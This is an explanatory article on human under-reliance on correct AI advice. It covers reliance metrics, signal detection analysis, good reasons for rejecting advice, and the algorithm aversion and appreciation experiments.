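# Under-reliance on correct AI advice: why human overseers reject good suggestions

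## What it means to reject correct advice

Under-reliance on AI advice is a person's failure to use correct advice, whether by rejecting, discounting or ignoring it. The advice may be an answer, a prediction or a proposed action, and it may come from a large language model, an image classifier or a simple statistical formula. In many settings, a human overseer decides whether the advice takes effect. The overseer might be a radiologist viewing a classifier's probabilities next to an X-ray, a loan officer with a credit score, or a programmer reviewing a proposed code change. Overseers can also make the opposite error, over-reliance, by accepting wrong advice.

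### Four outcomes

Advice is correct or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it, so each decision has four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are correct. The overseer accepts 81 of the correct proposals and 5 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 81 | 9 (under-reliance) | 90 |
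| Wrong advice | 5 (over-reliance) | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Each error has its own denominator. Under-reliance is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Over-reliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Going by the percentages, this overseer looks gullible, and the obvious remedy is to make her more suspicious. But she turned away nine good proposals and let through only five bad ones. Correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, so a low rate of mistaken rejection still adds up to more cases. (How much each case matters is a separate issue. One bad proposal that deletes a customer database could easily outweigh nine good ones.)

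An override is any final decision that differs from the AI advice, rightly or wrongly. The table contains 14 overrides, and nine of them are mistakes.

The overseer could change these numbers in two ways. She could lower her acceptance threshold, meaning how convincing advice has to look before she accepts it. She would then reject fewer than nine correct proposals, but would probably accept more than five wrong ones. Or she could improve her discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, which could reduce both errors. Someone who accepts everything has an under-reliance of zero and an over-reliance of 100%, with no discrimination, so neither rate means much without the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at working with AI, similarly concludes that a test of whether people catch AI errors also has to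 measure whether they leave correct output alone.

The table omits the overseer's own opinion before she saw the advice. Suppose she had already reached the right answer on 70 of the 90 correct proposals. We learn very little from her accepting those 70, since she may only have been keeping her own answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore treat such cases as uninformative about reliance, following a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. If all nine rejections were among the other 20 proposals, where she started out wrong, she refused correct advice in 45% of the cases where it could have helped her.

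So the same behaviour can give a rate of 10% or 45%, depending on the counting method, and researchers have not agreed on one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten counted every rejection of correct advice, and ten looked only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was correct, but not both. The other two used a scheme based on the AI's good or bad influence on the person. A figure for under-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

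### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley drew this distinction in 1997, when they surveyed research on how people deal with automation such as aircraft systems and alarms. In their terms, "use" means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Later writers on AI advice mostly call misuse "over-reliance" and disuse "under-reliance".

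They attribute disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a designer builds an alarm that catches every fault and sounds by mistake on only 1% of healthy flights. In 1,000 flights, the alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false. A crew that has learned to ignore it will one day ignore a real fault. This disuse originates with the designer, who set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering how rare the fault was.

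Disuse is somewhat broader than under-reliance on advice because it also covers machines that nobody switches on, which produce no advice that could be correct or incorrect.

### What under-reliance is easily confused with

Algorithm aversion, in the narrow sense that is useful here, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe people who often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, although research shows that such algorithms predict more accurately. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, find that writers now apply the term in three situations: when the algorithm is better, where preferring the human looks like a serious mistake; when nobody knows which is better, where it may or may not be a mistake; and when the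 human is better, where it seems sensible.

*Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) describes aversion as a biased assessment of the algorithm, so a count of rejections is at best indirect evidence of it. A clerk may dislike a scoring system but follow it every time because the manager insists. A doctor with no feelings about software may reject a correct reading because she misjudged the scan, and she might have rejected the same reading from a colleague. If she generally gives her own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants, psychologists call that egocentric discounting, and people do it with advice from humans too.

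In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use the term "automation neglect" for radiologists who give an AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading when they combine the two. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of a disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Given what she already knows, the AI's output is eight times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by eight, which gives 8 to 4, or 67%. In their model, a neglectful radiologist raises the AI's factor to a smaller power than the one she applies to her own odds. If she leaves her own odds unchanged and raises the AI's factor to the power one half, the factor falls from 8 to about 2.8 and she ends at 41%.

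With a cut-off of 50%, she now fails to treat a patient she should have treated. If the AI's factor had been 100, the same neglect would have left her at 71% instead of 96%, and she would still have treated the patient. An overseer can therefore show neglect in every case but reject the advice in only some.

Never asking the AI is different from rejecting its advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On some questions, the players saw the AI's suggestion and decided what to do with it. On others, the AI could answer by itself unless its team had muted it beforehand. After one AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ, the players promptly asked to mute it for the rest of the game. They lost any correct answers it would have given after that, but they never saw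 those answers and so did not reject them. Ignorance can have the same effect. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists, among the causes of disuse, an operator's failure to recognise that both an automated and a manual option are available.

Correct proposals can also be lost because the overseer runs out of time. Suppose the overseer in the table has an hour, gets through 60 of the 100 proposals, and the rest lapse. If the unread 40 are as good as the others, 36 correct proposals are lost, four times as many as she rejected in the original example. The log may record them all as "not accepted". To avoid losing those 36, she needs more time, fewer proposals, or a different rule for unread ones, since training her judgement wouldn't help.

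### Three awkward doctors

The definition is simple enough on paper. Some cases strain it.

A doctor can have a good reason to reject AI advice that turns out to be correct. For example, an AI that sees only a patient's X-ray reports that a cloudy patch is probably pneumonia. The doctor also knows that the patient has no cough, which makes cancer more likely, as Agarwal and colleagues explain in discussing the value of clinical history. She sets the AI's reading aside and investigates for cancer, but the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

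*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge whether someone relied on AI advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance judges the decision by whether the advice proved correct. Strategy-graded reliance judges it by whether the AI or the human should have been expected to do better, given what was known at the time. Fok and Weld object to grading by outcome, using an example from lending in which two applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

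That objection seems right about blame, but counting outcomes is still useful, because the correct advice went unused and the patient got the wrong investigation first. It seems best to use "under-reliance" to describe what happened to the advice, and to judge the overseer's competence separately, given the odds she faced.

The next doctor accepts a correct reading because it is late on Friday and he accepts every reading. He is counted in the top left cell of the table, with the 81. Grading him by strategy may not reveal a fault either, because if the AI generally outperforms him, Fok and Weld's rule recommends deferring to it, whatever his motive. Raees and Papangelis are stricter and regard a person who follows every suggestion of an accurate system as merely complying. This one case contains no error to record, so his habit shows up only across many cases, in the bottom row, when he also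 accepts wrong advice.

A third doctor adopts half of the advice. Sometimes the advice can be split into separate recommendations. If the AI correctly recommends an antibiotic and a hospital bed, and the doctor prescribes the antibiotic but sends the patient home, she accepted one recommendation and rejected the other. Numerical advice is harder to classify. If she had a dose of 20 mg in mind, the AI advises 40 mg, and she settles on 30 mg, she has moved half the distance from her first estimate to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. If 40 mg was right, she under-used the advice, but a yes-or-no count would record an override, just as it would for a colleague who stayed at 20 mg.

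Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a related objection to yes-or-no measures, which treat siding with the wrong party as equally bad whether the human and the AI were about equally likely to be right or one was much more likely to be. They would score the error by how much it reduces the payoff.

### Correct according to what?

Identifying under-reliance requires knowing which advice was correct. This is easy in a trivia game, where each question has a known answer. It may be impossible for some advice, because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisers, points out, personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. Researchers can still count how often people follow advice about whether to forgive a brother, but there is no agreed way to sort the refusals into mistakes and good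 decisions.

Medicine is often somewhere in between. Agarwal and colleagues needed to determine which conditions were present in the X-rays of 324 patients, but most chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for instance, can be established only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. So they asked five experienced chest radiologists for probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. They specify that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this standard, not with an unobserved truth, and they checked that their results held when they constructed the standard in other ways.

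A panel is probably the best option there, and averaging five experts' judgments should remove much of their individual error, but it can't remove errors that the experts share with the overseer. Suppose a panel decided which 10 proposals in the table were wrong. The overseer rejected five of those 10. If three of those five were in fact correct, and both the panel and the overseer missed what the AI detected, then her true under-reliance is 12 out of 93, about 13%, and the published figure of 10% is too low. The published figure can also be too high, if the panel endorsed AI advice that the overseer rightly rejected. But the more an AI detects that the profession as a whole misses, the more a panel drawn from that profession will tend to count rejections of good advice as justified.

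Judging advice by later outcomes avoids relying on the panel's opinions but has two other problems. One is chance, as with Fok and Weld's two borrowers. The other, which economists call the selective labels problem, is that the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose an AI advises a bank to approve a loan. If the loan officer approves it and the advice was wrong, the borrower defaults and the bank finds out. If she refuses it, the bank never learns whether the borrower would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records whether she rejected correct advice.

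## How to tell a mistaken rejection from a reasonable one

The bank could estimate how much correct advice its officers rejected by approving a random sample of the loans they wanted to refuse and seeing whether those borrowers repay. It is harder to tell whether the officers were wrong to reject that advice. Researchers have several measures of reliance, but most were designed for a narrower purpose.

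### Weight on advice

For numerical advice, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A shop manager expects to sell 40 coats next week. The AI forecasts 80, and she settles on 52. She has moved 12 of the 40 coats that separated her from the AI, so her weight on advice is 0.3. Zero would mean that she ignored the forecast, and 1 that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in the appendix to their review, which would turn 0.3 into 3.3.)

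Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate she and the AI usually are. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, she minimises her expected squared error by giving the AI a weight equal to her own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the AI is as accurate as she is, that weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half of hers, her error variance is four times the AI's, so the weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Her 0.3 would be about right if the AI's typical error were one and a half times hers. We can't tell whether she under-used the forecast without both track records, and knowing that the shop sold 75 coats that week isn't enough to establish them.

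Averaging the weights can also mislead. If three managers out of ten adopt the forecast and seven ignore it, their mean weight is 0.3, although none of them compromised. The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A manager who starts at 40, sees a forecast of 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3. If the forecast is 40, the formula divides by zero.

### Switching and holding firm

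When answers are simply right or wrong, many researchers use a pair of rates from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers then set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculate:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person started wrong and the advice was correct

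relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong

Someone who scores 100% on both always changes her mind when she should and never when she shouldn't.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30%, meaning they switched to correct advice about 30% of the time. Relative self-reliance was about 72%, meaning they kept about 72% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The researchers interpreted this as severe under-reliance combined with a high ability to recognise wrong advice. The second conclusion looks mistaken, because these people also switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time. They mostly kept their own answers, and whether the advice was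 correct made almost no difference.

It was also reasonable for participants to keep their own answers. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but the researchers selected the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those participants saw. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done slightly better on that sample by ignoring all of it. On an ordinary set of reviews, the AI would have been right in roughly five out of six disagreements (if its errors were unrelated to the participants'), and ignoring it would have led to many avoidable errors. Participants received no figure for the AI's accuracy and no feedback during the main task, so they could hardly have known which situation they were in.

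Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's also risks anchoring them to their initial guess. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point this out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and add that many real decisions involve no separate human answer before the AI's. A radiologist who has typed "no fracture" may be harder to persuade than one who has only glanced at the scan. If so, the procedure creates some of the under-reliance that it measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used this procedure.

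Both rates assume that an answer is either right or wrong, which suits judging a hotel review better than planning an essay. For partly correct answers, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from large language models, counts refusing advice as a mistake if following it would have improved the person's score.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

The near-identical 30% and 28% in the hotel experiment show why researchers need to separate how much advice people take from how well they choose it. They can do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out faint signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

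The model is simple. Each piece of advice strikes the overseer as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she accepts whatever passes her threshold. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The overseer in the opening example of 100 proposals accepted 81 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If her discrimination stays fixed and only her threshold moves, the model gives these results, rounded to whole proposals:

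| Threshold | Correct advice rejected (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more lenient | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Original | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Half a standard deviation stricter | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| One standard deviation stricter | 35 | 2 | 37 |

Moving from the original threshold to the strictest one cuts over-reliance from 50% to 16% but raises under-reliance from 10% to 39%. A manager who tracked only over-reliance would see an improvement, even though she is no better at telling good proposals from bad.

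Dividing one rate by the other doesn't solve this. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports a ratio of reliance on correct advice to reliance on wrong advice. The same kind of ratio for the overseer in the table climbs from 1.8 to almost 4 as she gets stricter, so a change in threshold alone would look like better judgement.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no decisions, an overseer working with a 90% accurate AI will be less accurate than the AI alone if she accepts less than 80% of its advice, even if every proposal she accepts is correct. At the strictest threshold in the table, she accepts only about 57 out of 100 proposals. Accepting advice as often as the AI is correct doesn't guarantee good decisions either. With a 70% accurate AI, someone who accepts 70% of its advice could be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, and would average 58% if she chose which advice to accept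 at random.

So where should the threshold be? She should accept advice when the probability that it is correct exceeds

cost of accepting wrong advice / (cost of accepting wrong advice + cost of rejecting correct advice)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, this break-even point is 50%. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as harmful, it is 90%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* expresses the same principle as a threshold on the likelihood ratio and treats both over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as departures from it. For the overseer in the table, the nine-to-one ratio puts the best threshold a little over half a standard deviation above the original. She would then reject about 23 of the 90 correct proposals, an under-reliance of 26%. Given how well she can tell proposals apart, any other threshold would do more harm.

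In practice, people seem to have trouble with both discrimination and threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which is weak discrimination. People also switched too rarely. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so they would have done better by always adopting its answer than by making their own choices, which were right in about 52%. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

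The same distinction helps in judging remedies. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice, which looks like a lower threshold for accepting advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that people pricing used cars accepted more advice when they could see that the AI's photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

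An overseer who examines the case herself also has a threshold for her own evidence, and this threshold should depend on the AI's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives that a person working with an alarm should need less evidence to report a threat when the alarm sounds than when it is silent. A baggage screener who requires an equally suspicious shape in both situations is ignoring the alarm, even when her decision agrees with it.

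All of these estimates are shaky when the test is small. If an overseer sees three wrong proposals and accepts none, z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, which makes her acceptance rate 0.5/4, or 12.5%. This makes z finite, but three cases are still too few to learn much about her.

### Comparing people with an ideal overseer

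Guo and colleagues compare the overseer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. The ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two answers, so only cases where they differ matter. A person's reliance level is the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI.

Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Omar, give the same first answers on a set of X-rays, and the AI disagrees with them on 40, of which 20 are sharp and 20 are blurred. The AI is right on 18 of the sharp ones but only six of the blurred ones. Whenever the AI is wrong, the doctors' first answer is right. Ruth follows the AI on half of the X-rays of each kind, chosen roughly at random. Omar follows it on ten of the sharp ones and keeps his own answer on the other 30.

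| | Followed AI on sharp X-rays | Followed AI on blurred X-rays | Right (of 40) | Correct advice rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 20 | 0 | 32 | 6 |
| Ruth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Omar | 10 | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Always follow the AI | 20 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

Ruth follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but on the wrong X-rays. Omar chooses the right X-rays but follows the AI on too few of them. To separate these two faults, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did but can pick the best cases for it. The accuracy lost through that restriction is the reliance loss, and any further accuracy the real person loses is the discrimination loss. They divide both by the unrestricted ideal's improvement over the better of always following the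 AI and never following it, which here is 32 − 24 = 8. Omar has a reliance loss of 8/8 = 1 and no discrimination loss. Ruth has a discrimination loss of 12/8 = 1.5 and no reliance loss.

Omar rejected more correct advice than Ruth and still did better. Even the ideal decision-maker rejected six correct answers, a quarter of all the correct advice, because they were about blurred X-rays, on which the AI was usually wrong. Nobody with the same information could have accepted those six without also accepting fourteen wrong answers.

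Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it somewhat too often overall, but nearly all of their performance loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would barely improve on always following it. Participants therefore had little to gain from rejecting its advice.

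The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right in similar cases. In their main figures, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker treat the recorded outcomes as known, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases. More fundamentally, the ideal decision-maker knows both track records, which a new overseer does not, and sees only what the researchers recorded. Falling short of this benchmark therefore doesn't show that someone reasoned badly.

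### Good reasons to reject correct advice

An overseer may know something that the AI doesn't, like the doctor who set aside a reading of pneumonia because the patient had no cough. But overseers nearly always know something extra, and much of it is useless, like the firmness of a loan applicant's handshake. Private information justifies a rejection only if it pushes the odds that the AI is correct below the break-even point.

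Being unable to check a piece of advice does not always justify rejecting it. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. An overseer who can't verify it has to go by the AI's track record. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that when errors follow no recognisable pattern, an overseer concerned only with accuracy should always follow an AI that is better than she is and never follow one that is worse. So being unable to check is a poor reason to reject some of a proven system's advice, but a good reason to reject all the advice of a system with no record on this kind of task, if the overseer has a decent record of her own.

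Rejecting advice that is very probably correct can be reasonable if a mistake would do enough harm and checking would take too long. Suppose a programmer thinks a proposed change to a payment system is 95% likely to be fine. A good change would save her an hour, a bad one would take 30 hours to repair, and checking would take two. If she accepts it unchecked, her expected result is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30, a loss of about half an hour. Checking would take longer than the change could save, so she rejects it. If her estimate is right, she will be turning down correct advice in 19 out of 20 such cases. She needs a faster way to test changes or an easy way to undo them, and telling her to trust the AI more would be bad advice.

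An adviser's interests may also differ from the client's. Schemmer and colleagues mention financial advisers who recommend the products that pay them the largest bonus. Suppose an honest system recommends a fund to 80% of the clients it suits and 20% of those it doesn't. A client who starts out 50% confident that the fund suits her should become 80% confident after a recommendation. A system built to sell recommends the fund to everybody, so its recommendation should leave her at 50%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either system, she should end at 60%. She may then reasonably keep her money in the bank, even if the system was honest and the fund would have suited her. This argument is much weaker for a tool that a hospital designed for its own doctors.

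### What would show that a rejection was a mistake

A single case rarely shows whether a rejection was mistaken, because almost any refusal fits one of these excuses. Better evidence comes from a group of cases that looked alike to the overseer when she decided. Suppose a hospital finds 200 overrides in which doctors noted that the patient's history didn't fit the AI's diagnosis, and the AI turns out to have been right in 150 of them. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, doctors should accept the AI's diagnosis when it is right more than 50% of the time in such cases. It was right 75% of the time, so overriding it on these grounds was a bad policy, even though the doctors were right in 50 cases. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is nine times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the threshold rises to 90%, and the same overrides were reasonable even though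 three quarters of them rejected correct advice.

The doctors also need to have been able to know this. Before anyone counted how often overrides were right, a doctor could honestly believe that hers usually were. If she carries on in the same way after seeing the figures, and wrongly rejecting advice does as much harm as wrongly accepting it, her rejections are much harder to defend. Similarly, people in Berger and colleagues' study lost accuracy by not switching to the AI's answer more often, but that was a mistake in their reasoning only if they had grounds for thinking that the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them.

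Experimenters can rule out reasonable grounds for rejecting advice by giving people the same information as the AI, telling them its accuracy on similar cases, and paying them equally for avoiding either kind of error. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and who knows that the AI is right in most disagreements, then has no good reason to keep her own answer. Experimenters can also present identical advice, with an identical track record, as a colleague's. If people accept it from the colleague but reject it from the AI, private information and unequal consequences of errors can't explain the difference, though doubts about motives might. Outside the laboratory, an organisation can ask overseers to write down their reason for rejecting advice before they learn the outcome, so that they can't invent a better one afterwards.

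Most existing studies are better at ruling out valid reasons for rejecting advice than at measuring how often people have them. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and that only eight measured under-reliance separately, compared with thirteen for over-reliance. A cardiologist has far more private information and far more at stake than an online worker judging hotel reviews, so the rate at which online workers mistakenly reject advice is a poor guide to how many of her overrides are mistakes.

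## Algorithm aversion: losing confidence in a machine after seeing it err

Experiments with lay participants are more useful for finding out why people reject advice. The best-known explanation is that they have seen the machine err. Dietvorst and colleagues argued in 2015 that people are often willing to use an algorithm until they watch it perform. Every forecaster makes errors, and seeing the algorithm's errors puts people off even if they are smaller than those of the human alternative.

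### Betting on a person or a formula

They tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read real students' application data, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student would rank among classmates on a measure of later success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, again with a model as the alternative.

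The basic design had four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts. A third did both, and so saw their own errors next to the model's. The control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose one or the other for all ten. (In the airline studies, people had ten practice rounds and then bet on a single forecast, worth $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.)

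The model was the better choice. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. In the first admissions study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

In all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The published test statistics imply that in the first admissions study, people who had watched both forecasters were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it at all. They imply a gap of a little over 20 points in another admissions study, where the human alternative was a different participant, and gaps of about 13 and 15 points in the airline studies.

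Of the people who watched both forecasters, 83% across the five studies saw the model do better. The effect remained when the researchers left out the other 17%, although in the smaller airline study it was then too weak to rule out chance. The researchers ran the larger airline study, with 1,036 people, as a direct replication because some similar earlier experiments had produced weaker results, and it confirmed the effect. Even among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

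### Why a mistake costs an algorithm more

Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a bad detour will probably shrug it off, but may stop using a satnav that recommended one. Participants in the admissions studies rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. These are averages across the relevant groups:

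| Forecaster | Not seen performing | Seen performing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (alternative: oneself) | 3.11 | 2.56 | 0.55 |
| Oneself | 2.65 | 2.57 | 0.08 |
| Model (alternative: another participant) | 3.29 | 2.87 | 0.42 |
| Another participant | 3.06 | 2.88 | 0.18 |

Unfamiliarity with the model, rather than bias against it, could explain some of this. People have a lifetime of experience with their own judgement, so 15 more forecasts teach them little about it, whereas the model is new to them. But the other participant was also new to them, and they lost less than half as much confidence in that person as in the model.

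Some of the lost confidence was also undeserved. In the larger airline study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected about 16, which was more realistic but still far too high. They also became too pessimistic about the model's typical error, estimating it at 6.5 ranks when it had been 4.4. Their estimate of their own error, 8.3 ranks, was almost exactly right.

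Even so, on average they knew that the model was more accurate. Many choices seem to have depended on how people broke ties. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. An algorithm apparently has to look better than the person before people will bet on it.

Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This was a poor reason to rely on a human here, because nobody received feedback to learn from during the paid forecasts.

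### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to reduce the aversion by letting people change the algorithm's forecasts a little. Participants predicted either high-school students' percentiles on a maths test or the airline ranks. The researchers told them the model's average error, 17.5 percentiles on the maths task and 4.3 ranks on the airline task. Some participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, while others could choose the model and then adjust its forecasts within limits.

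| Task | Changes permitted | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores (laboratory) | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Airline ranks (online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on every forecast | 75% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% |
| Maths scores (online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
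| | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |

The size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference. On average, people allowed to move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those allowed up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

In both maths experiments, people who could make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts had smaller errors than people who had to use them unchanged or not at all, because more of them used the model. The airline experiment showed the same pattern less clearly. In that experiment, 77% of the people who could change half of the forecasts by any amount chose the model, but they did no better than the group that couldn't adjust it, because their large changes removed the benefit of using it.

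A further experiment tested whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts still helps after they get feedback. People made ten forecasts of maths scores with the model, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had to use the model's exact forecasts became less satisfied and less confident after the feedback. Those who could adjust the forecasts showed no significant drop in either, and 30% of them then chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who couldn't adjust them.

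In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3, those who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles by 17.9, and those who used them unchanged by 18.2. People chose these methods themselves, so careful forecasters may have chosen the better ones. But the researchers also varied which options they offered, and people offered limited adjustment did better than those offered unlimited adjustment instead.

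Moving a forecast by up to 2 percentiles probably does little for its accuracy when it is typically off by 17.5. The permission to adjust helped because it got people to use the model at all. This is easy to offer when the advice is a number. The equivalent is less obvious for a radiologist whose AI reports a fracture, because that finding can't be adjusted slightly. Letting people make small adjustments might also make them more willing to use a bad model.

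### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported results that look like the opposite of algorithm aversion. The researchers gave people identical advice with different labels and measured weight on advice, which is how far people moved their estimates toward it. When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way if the advice was attributed to "an algorithm" and 30% if it was attributed to other participants. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive and funny.

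Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security on the weight-guessing task and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The lay participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants, who relied on it more.

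The professionals were just as dismissive of human advice, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. The loss of accuracy was also measured on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of findings are mostly compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no evidence of the algorithm's performance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had also seen none either preferred the model to the human or were about evenly split. When Logg and colleagues reused the materials from the airline studies without any practice rounds, 66% of people bet on the algorithm rather than on themselves.

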